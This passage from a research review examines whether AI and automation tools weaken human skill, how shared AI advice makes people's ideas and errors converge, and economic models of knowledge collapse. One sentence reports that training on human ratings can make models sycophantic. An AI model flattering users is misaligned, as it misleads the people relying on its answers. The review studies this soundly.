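The mathematics students took their exam in the same session as their practice, and the programmers took their quiz straight after the task. Of these trials, the one with the longest delay between AI help and the test was Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, which randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study topics in artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or without any AI. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%. The reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120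 students took the test, so part of the gap could be due to which students came back.

This is hard to reconcile with the gain that lasted a week at Middlebury. Barcaui's students studied in their own way, so some may have used ChatGPT to get through the material quickly, which the Middlebury students had little reason to do. Barcaui expected people who study with AI to forget faster because they put in less effort at the start. However, a lower score after 45 days could also mean that they had learned less in the first place, rather than forgotten it faster.

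## Do specialised tools weaken skill as well?

A narrow tool might seem safer than a chatbot that answers everything. A program that only marks polyps on a screen doesn't interfere with the rest of a doctor's thinking, and a calculator doesn't give personal advice. Narrow tools have also existed for much longer, so researchers can study people who already had a skill when the tool arrived, which most of the chatbot trials couldn't do.

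### What happens to an operator who only watches?

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

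Operators who only watch a process don't get the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator can move the process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and set the process swinging. She then can't easily tell whether a fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. And she has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

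Watching is also hard, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the plant to manual control.

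If Bainbridge is right, a more reliable system weakens operators' skills more, because they take over less often. She based her argument on studies of control and attention, and didn't test the same operators before and after automation.

### Did endoscopists get worse at finding polyps?

The best-known test of this kind for AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark anything on the live camera image that looks like a polyp.

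Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that got such a system at the end of 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Once installed, the system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before it arrived with 648 that the doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. (The rates after AI for each centre follow from the paper's counts.)

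| Centre | Detection rate before AI arrived | Rate without AI, after it arrived | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

The overall fall has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably at an earlier stage.

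The study was observational and had no centres without AI for comparison. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination or how long the doctors spent looking.

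The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. The tool usually helps, so if only unaided skill had fallen, the rate with AI should have been higher than the old rate. It was slightly lower, at 25.3%, though that difference could be chance. Either the doctors had become less attentive even with the tool on, or the patients had changed.

Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. But the two low rates should then have risen, and neither did.

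The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women in the group account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. With so few doctors, I wouldn't read this as a difference between women and men. It may reflect what happened to a few individuals.

 

The disuse that Bainbridge described probably wasn't the cause. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and skill built over decades is unlikely to fade in three months at that rate of practice. They may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the marker. In a 2022 experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the image when such a system was on.

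### Have later studies found the same?

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggested that the doctors were reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This might be a good trade, but the Polish results show no gain to offset the loss. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to the letters, called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

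Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
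|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This is weak reassurance about the inexperienced doctors, because the phases were on average 17 months apart and trainees might have improved in that time without the tool. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most late-career endoscopists had stopped using the tool, while early-career ones often responded to every alert.

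Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. Their measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor may be most likely to miss.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection without AI either. They compared 4,712 matched examinations, half of them with AI, over three years at one Japanese centre. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, points out that the team included developers of the system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), describes a more worrying pattern in the same data, in which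 doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The tool may have drawn their attention to trivial growths, which would be a problem with using it rather than a loss of skill.

Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Suppose the tool raises the detection rate by g points when it is on and lowers it by l points when it is off, both compared with doctors who never had it. If it is on for a share a of examinations, detection improves overall when ag > (1 − a)l, or a > l/(g + l). *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4.2 points at sites that got the tool and fell by 0.7 at sites that didn't, which puts g at about 4.9. With the Polish figure of 6.0 for l, the tool would have to be on for more than 55% of examinations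 to improve detection overall.

A hospital that leaves its polyp detector on all day would easily pass. Bainbridge's operators are worse off than doctors whose detector breaks down, because the operators' automation tends to fail when the process is already in trouble, while a broken detector doesn't make the bowel any harder to examine.

### Do people miss what the tool misses?

Long before current AI, radiologists used programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for them to look at again. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared about 496,000 American mammograms that radiologists read with such a program and 130,000 that they read without one. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the program and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among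 the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the program. The program wasn't assigned at random, so the cases may also have differed.

The program's effect depends largely on whether it marks the cancer. In one comparison reported by the trade magazine Patient Care, doctors found 37.4% of unmarked cancers alone and 30.1% with the program. It made almost no difference for marked cancers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the readings of 50 professionals on 180 mammograms. The program raised detection of easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 weaker readers and lowered detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six best.

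In these cases of automation bias, the readers did worse while they had the tool, but nobody checked whether they had become worse without it. Newer systems have done much better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. By Bainbridge's argument, less reading should eventually mean less skill, but the trial's published analyses don't include a test of the radiologists without AI.

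### Which flying skills do pilots lose?

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft that they could have kept level, and all 228 people on board died. The crash illustrates Bainbridge's problem, though one crash can't show that automation had eroded the pilots' skill.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation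 was flying did worse on these tasks. There was no earlier test for comparison, so some pilots may never have been good at them.

Manual control can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with more recent practice tended to fly more precisely. These included short-haul pilots, who land far more often than long-haul pilots.

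### Satellite navigation, calculators and accounting software

Drivers learn the layout of a town by choosing routes and noticing where to turn, and a navigation app does both for them. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When the researchers retested 13 of them three years later, the heavier users had declined more. People who used GPS more didn't report a poorer sense of direction, which is some evidence that poor navigation skills didn't cause the heavier use. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't assign them to use GPS.

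There is more evidence on calculators, and it is more reassuring. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did at least as well with pencil and paper. The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils. In 2003, Aimee Ellington analysed 54 studies and found that calculator use didn't harm pupils' skills when they were tested without calculators, and improved them when calculators were part of both the teaching and the testing. These pupils were still learning arithmetic in class, so the studies don't show what happens to adults who have gone decades without doing it by hand.

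*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues at a firm that had used an automated accounting system for over a decade. When the system was withdrawn, the firm's accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a single case and the system wasn't AI, but the accountants had once known how to do the work.

### Why did Go players improve?

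Computers were much weaker than professionals at the board game Go until AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. For *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

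Professionals can't consult a program during a tournament game, so they made these decisions unaided. Between games, they can use one to try a move, see how it changes the estimated chance of winning, and follow the likely replies. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that opening play improved after such a program became publicly available, especially among younger players. Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise, so better moves there don't necessarily mean better understanding. There was also no group of professionals without access to the programs to compare with, although a sudden improvement after decades of little change is hard to attribute to anything else.

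### When does a tool cost people a skill?

| Tool | Step it takes over | Practice without it | Unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp detector | Spotting possible polyps | About half of examinations in Poland | Fell in Poland, no clear fall in Norway or Japan |
| Cockpit automation | Steering and tracking position | Some manual flying, and simulators | Steering mostly intact, tracking weaker |
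| Satellite navigation | Choosing the route | Little for heavy users | Worse among heavy users |
| Classroom calculator | Arithmetic | Regular written work | Mostly unharmed |
| Accounting system | Routine accounting tasks | None for years | Several tasks forgotten |
| Go program | Nothing during a game | Every tournament game | Improved |

A tool can reduce people's practice only in the step it takes over, so it matters whether that step is the skill they want to keep. A pupil learning to set up equations loses little if a calculator does the multiplication, but a nine-year-old learning multiplication may lose a lot. Go players still choose their own moves, whereas the mathematics students who did badly after using an unrestricted chatbot had let it solve the problems they were supposed to practise.

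Regular practice seems to protect a skill even when a tool could do the work. The accountants, who had no practice, lost their skill, but the pupils and Go players, who practised a lot, did not. The Polish doctors are the exception, because they also had plenty of practice. If their skill really declined, practice isn't enough when people come to expect help and look less carefully without it.

Understanding why a tool made its choice probably matters more for improving a skill than for avoiding its loss. Calculators mostly do no harm to skill, even though they don't show their reasoning. Go players improved with a program that let them test their own ideas against its preferred move. The polyp detector shows where to look but not why, and the Norwegian trainees had lost most of their gain after they stopped having access to the tool. This comparison is only suggestive, because Go professionals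 differ from trainee doctors in many ways, including how much time they have to study.

### Does practising without the tool help?

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that wasn't feasible. Aviation uses both methods. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage manual flying in suitable conditions.

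Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that recent practice helps, but rehearsing an emergency does not fully prepare pilots to meet it unexpectedly. In another simulator study, from 2013, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had trained for. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported in 2018 that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios handled a surprise better than those who had practised a fixed routine. Both studies were small, but they fit Bainbridge's warning that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies.

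In medicine, practising without AI is still mostly a proposed remedy for deskilling. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work with the AI off and keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career endoscopists practise both ways. Mori told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution yet. Doctors in the Polish study were already working without AI on many days, which is a reason to test the remedy before relying on it. Separate records seem worth keeping in any case, because a hospital that only measures performance with the tool on can't detect a loss of unaided skill.

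### Could a general system weaken judgement itself?

A narrow tool can weaken only a narrow skill. An endoscopist who has become careless in looking for polyps can still decide whether a frail patient should have the examination. A chatbot, by contrast, can weigh reasons on behalf of the woman deciding about her father's driving, and do the same when she considers changing jobs or forgiving a friend.

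Nobody has shown that using a single answering system erodes a person's general ability to weigh reasons. The chatbot trials tested narrower abilities, mostly soon after use. The studies of narrow tools can't settle the question either, though Casner's pilots are a reason for concern, because they kept their manual flying skills better than the habit of thinking ahead.

Weighing reasons may also be a more robust skill than spotting polyps, because people practise it in arguments at dinner, at work and whenever two friends want different things from them. It may be several skills rather than one, in which case someone could get worse at family decisions but stay good at financial ones. Any test for a lasting loss would therefore have to cover several unrelated kinds of decision.

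## Does a shared system make people think alike and err together?

A group's judgement can get worse even if none of its members loses any skill, because its accuracy also depends on whether they all make the same mistakes.

### Why do independent errors matter?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a jury's majority verdict would be right. The modern form of his theorem says that if each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply this theorem to AI in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

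Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 of them make a mistake on the same question.

If these people all defer to an oracle that is right 90% of the time, each person does much better, but the majority can only be as good as the oracle. If only 20 people defer, the majority is almost always right when the oracle is right. When the oracle is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 81 people are, which happens about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 93%.

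| People who defer | Average accuracy per person | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| All 101 | 90% | 90% |

Each person who defers becomes more accurate, so nobody has a personal reason to stop. But everyone deferring would help the majority only if the oracle were right more than 98% of the time.

But the 98% figure assumes that people err independently. Real people's errors are correlated before any AI arrives, because they read the same newspapers and learn the same things at school. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being right on four questions in five, but only a 20% chance on the fifth, which is misleading. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority now fails on nearly every misleading question, so it is right only 80% of the time. The same oracle would improve this group's majority verdicts as well as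 its members' individual answers. The harm from a shared oracle therefore depends on how independent people's errors would be without it.

The calculation also assumes that people vote. If 101 families separately look up whether a common medicine makes it unsafe to drive, there is no majority verdict for the oracle to make less accurate, and it cuts the average number of families who get the answer wrong from about 40 to about 10. But when the oracle is wrong, all the families are wrong, and none has a neighbour who found the right answer.

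### Can a more accurate shared system leave everyone worse off?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that the algorithm will fail everywhere at once, as a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

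In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm chooses from a separate ranking, which may identify a good candidate the first ranking placed too low.

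For example, take three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. Suppose a firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the expected value of a firm's hire is as follows:

| | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
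| This firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and get 6.18, when they could have had 6.21.

The loss here is tiny, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 61% of the time. One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples has a loss of about 4%, and under another standard ranking model monoculture makes no difference. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different one), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that in a more general version of the hiring model the firms always get at least half of the best achievable total. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. They call the result reassuring. Losing half would still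 be a disaster, but that is the most the firms could lose, and real losses may be far smaller.

The argument depends on people competing for something scarce, so it applies much better to hiring, or to investors looking for neglected companies, than to factual questions, where two people can both use the same right answer. It also leaves out a different harm to applicants, since anyone the shared algorithm underrates may be turned down everywhere.

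### Do people who use AI come up with the same ideas?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative and better written, but the stories were also more alike. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar result from Barrett Anderson and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT with another aid to creativity. Different ChatGPT users came up with more similar ideas, but each user's own list was as varied as anyone else's, so a user could not have noticed the convergence by looking at her own list.

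In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested which kind of AI help causes this. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas supplied by AI, or with AI helping only to explain metaphors they had thought of themselves. The researchers turned each metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Higher scores mean the metaphors were more alike.

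| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike only when AI supplied the ideas. Raters also scored the individual metaphors in that group higher, so writers have a reason to choose the method that reduces variety. When the researchers compared the metaphors and explanations together, the responses from the group that had AI help with the explanation were also more alike than those from people without AI, probably because the AI had polished everyone's wording in the same way.

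AI doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before asking for an idea of their own. Groups that saw many AI examples produced a wider range of ideas, but not better ones. Participants couldn't ask the AI to do the task for them, which may explain why their ideas didn't become more alike.

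There is a little evidence that convergence can continue after people stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Qinghan Liu and colleagues had 61 students do creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without. When the ChatGPT users later worked without it, including a month afterwards, their creativity had fallen back to its earlier level but their ideas were still unusually similar. Ghosh and colleagues also cite the essay study by Kosmyna and colleagues as evidence that convergence persists, but neither study is large enough to show how common or lasting the effect is.

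### Do different companies' models give the same answers?

If different companies' chatbots give similar answers, asking a second one adds less than it seems to. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means the same. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

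It is hard to know what counts as a high score. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

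Some real convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of all same-request pairs did, even with settings meant to increase variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured what people would write today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of them came from AI.

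*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers with essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times*. Within a debate, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3% of those from five companies' models. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the anxious pursuit of sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did.

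The gap is probably smaller in ordinary life, because the newspaper invited its writers and an editor has good reason not to invite five people who agree. Kim and colleagues also used only one representative argument from each model in this comparison, which leaves out the less common arguments that the same model sometimes gave.

Changing the prompt can make a model's essays more varied. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of a model's main arguments were unique. A typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made, and it more often missed those that only one person had thought of. That is a loss if models replace a public debate, but a user would usually hear even fewer of those arguments from one friend.

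Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied metaphors by rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, so part of the extra variety may be in the metaphors' wording rather than the ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that models from different companies still drew on much the same range.

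### Does training make a model's answers more alike?

Training models on people's ratings can make them sycophantic and may also narrow the range of their answers. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that such alignment training had cut the entropy of models' answers, a measure of how widely they spread, by roughly 50%. The untuned versions were closer to the real spread of human opinion. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He also found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, a tuned model, produced less varied work as a group, while those who used the untuned GPT-3 did not.

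All of these models are now old, so the 50% shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Later studies have measured other things. The 15 newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested repeated themselves about as much as those in the Hivemind study, with an average similarity of 0.805. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on real philosophers' opinions, and the entropy of its answers fell by 8.6%. That figure comes from one extra round of training on one model, so comparing it with the 50% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

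Training is also meant to narrow a model's answers to some extent. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that more accurate and less toxic answers will naturally be less varied, and argues that the harm comes from people no longer encountering views outside a narrow set. A model that gave six different boiling points for water would be more diverse but less useful. The case for variety is much stronger where informed people disagree, and researchers have proposed training methods that preserve more variety.

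### Can a model invent a consensus?

Philosophers disagree widely, so they are a good test of whether models reproduce differences of opinion. Shi and Haupt gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked how each philosopher would answer 100 questions. The philosophers' real answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. The models also relied on stereotypes. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour Aristotle's account of practical reason, but in the simulations the average gap was 69 points.

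This is probably due in part to the settings, since Shi and Haupt had each model give its most likely answer every time. If 60% of the specialists in a field hold some view, a model that always picks the most likely answer will attribute it to all of them. The real philosophers also skipped 81% of the questions, and their answers to the rest may not show how much they disagree about the ones they skipped.

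An oracle can create a false consensus in the same way. If a slim majority of experts favours one side of a dispute and a chatbot always gives the most likely view, everyone who asks may accept that view without knowing that the experts are divided.

Models can still get the average right. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) found that simulated physicists and philosophers of science differed from real ones by only about 9% in their average agreement with 30 statements. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models' answers with 45,983 answers from leading economists. The models mostly matched the economists' consensus but did worse where they disagreed with each other. These results are consistent with Shi and Haupt's, because a simulation can have the right average but far too little spread.

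Simulated discussion doesn't necessarily restore the disagreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. In the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and agreement among the AI agents did not predict whether they were right.

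### Do the models share mistakes, and have people picked them up?

Agreement among several advisers is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose three advisers are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only one question in a thousand, and a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 90% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the user sees the same unanimous answer in both cases.

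To measure how far models share errors, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together perfectly. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect a single noisy forecaster.

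This probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Nearly everyone fails to predict a surprising event, so even forecasters who worked separately would have correlated errors on questions like these. The human figures come from other research, and a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Whatever causes the correlation, a second model will often fail to correct the first for a user who consults both.

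Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect as people learned more about the likely outcomes. The test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for more than two months, so it can't show whether years of heavy use have made forecasters' errors more alike.

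## Can better AI advice leave a society knowing less?

People who ask an AI system a question usually skip some of the work of finding the answer themselves. If the answer is good, they may lose little, but others may lose something because people who work things out often share what they find. Two economic models from 2026 describe how a society could end up knowing less this way, even though each user has a good reason to ask.

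### How can good advice harm other people?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides knowledge into two kinds, and good decisions need both. General knowledge, such as how eyesight changes with age, is useful to many people. Context-specific knowledge, such as how well a particular 79-year-old sees at dusk, concerns one person's situation.

People often learn both at once. The woman reads about older drivers and goes out in the car with her father to learn what to do about him. She also learns a little that would help other families, and some of it reaches them through a forum post or a chat with a neighbour, but she gets almost nothing in return for helping them. If an AI adviser tells her what to do about her father, she puts less effort into learning, and the other families miss out on what she would have passed on. The effect is the same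 whether the advice comes from one company or six.

One missing forum post hardly matters, but millions might, because general knowledge goes out of date as new medicines, rules and cars appear. Personal knowledge also becomes less useful when general knowledge is scarce. The father's exact eye-test result is little help to someone who doesn't know what result is safe. Each generation may therefore inherit less knowledge, have less reason to learn, and pass on even less.

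### The model in equations

In each period, people choose how much effort to put into learning, then make one guess about the general question and one about their own situation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | A person's learning effort |
| X | Precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares |
| Y | Precision of what she knows about her own situation |
| T | Precision of the AI's personal advice |
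| v | What she knows about her situation without effort or AI |
| u, a | Private and shared knowledge gained per unit of effort |
| I | Number of people who pool what they learn |
| S | How fast the world changes |
| k | How steeply the cost of effort rises |
| g, c | Value of a right general guess, and the extra value if the personal guess is right too |

Precision is one divided by the variance of a guess's error, so a higher number means a sharper guess. H(x) is the chance that a guess of precision x falls within one unit of the truth, which is 68% for a precision of 1 and 84% for a precision of 2. A person's expected payoff is:

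gH(X) + cH(X)H(Y) − e^k/k, where Y = v + ue + T

Personal knowledge pays only in combination with general knowledge, which is why H(Y) is multiplied by H(X). Effort and AI advice simply add up in Y, so one can replace the other. She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

c × H(X) × u × h(v + ue + T) = e^(k−1)

Here h is the slope of H, which gets flatter as precision rises. Better advice therefore reduces the gain from effort, while more general knowledge increases it. Her own contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her, so it plays no part in her choice. It does affect the next generation:

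1/X(next) = 1/(X + aIe) + S

Everyone's discoveries add aIe to the shared stock, and then change in the world makes it less precise.

Suppose k is 2, g is 0 and everything else is 1. Without AI, a person chooses an effort of about 0.144. With advice of precision 1, she chooses about 0.067, less than half as much. That is the immediate effect, with X held at 1. If X is left to settle at its long-run level, the same equations give:

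| Precision of AI advice | Long-run effort | Long-run shared knowledge | Payoff of the first generation with AI | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.086 | 0.253 | – | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.202 | 0.302 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.163 | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.108 | 0.353 | 0.236 |

The first generation always gains, because it combines the new advice with general knowledge that earlier generations worked to build. With advice of precision 1, its payoff is about a fifth higher than it would have been without AI, but later generations end up slightly worse off than they would have been. Less accurate advice, at precision 0.5, leaves every generation a little better off. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". The numbers in the table only illustrate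 the mechanism, since nobody has measured the parameters.

### When does shared knowledge collapse?

In this example, shared knowledge shrinks but settles above zero. It would collapse only if people's effort responded more strongly to the rewards for effort, which in the model means a lower k.

When X is small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(k − 1)). If X halves, the effort needed to keep it steady falls by 75%. With k at 2, people cut their effort by only about 29%, so X recovers. With k at 1.2, they cut it by about 82%, so X falls further. The threshold between recovery and further decline is k = 1.25.

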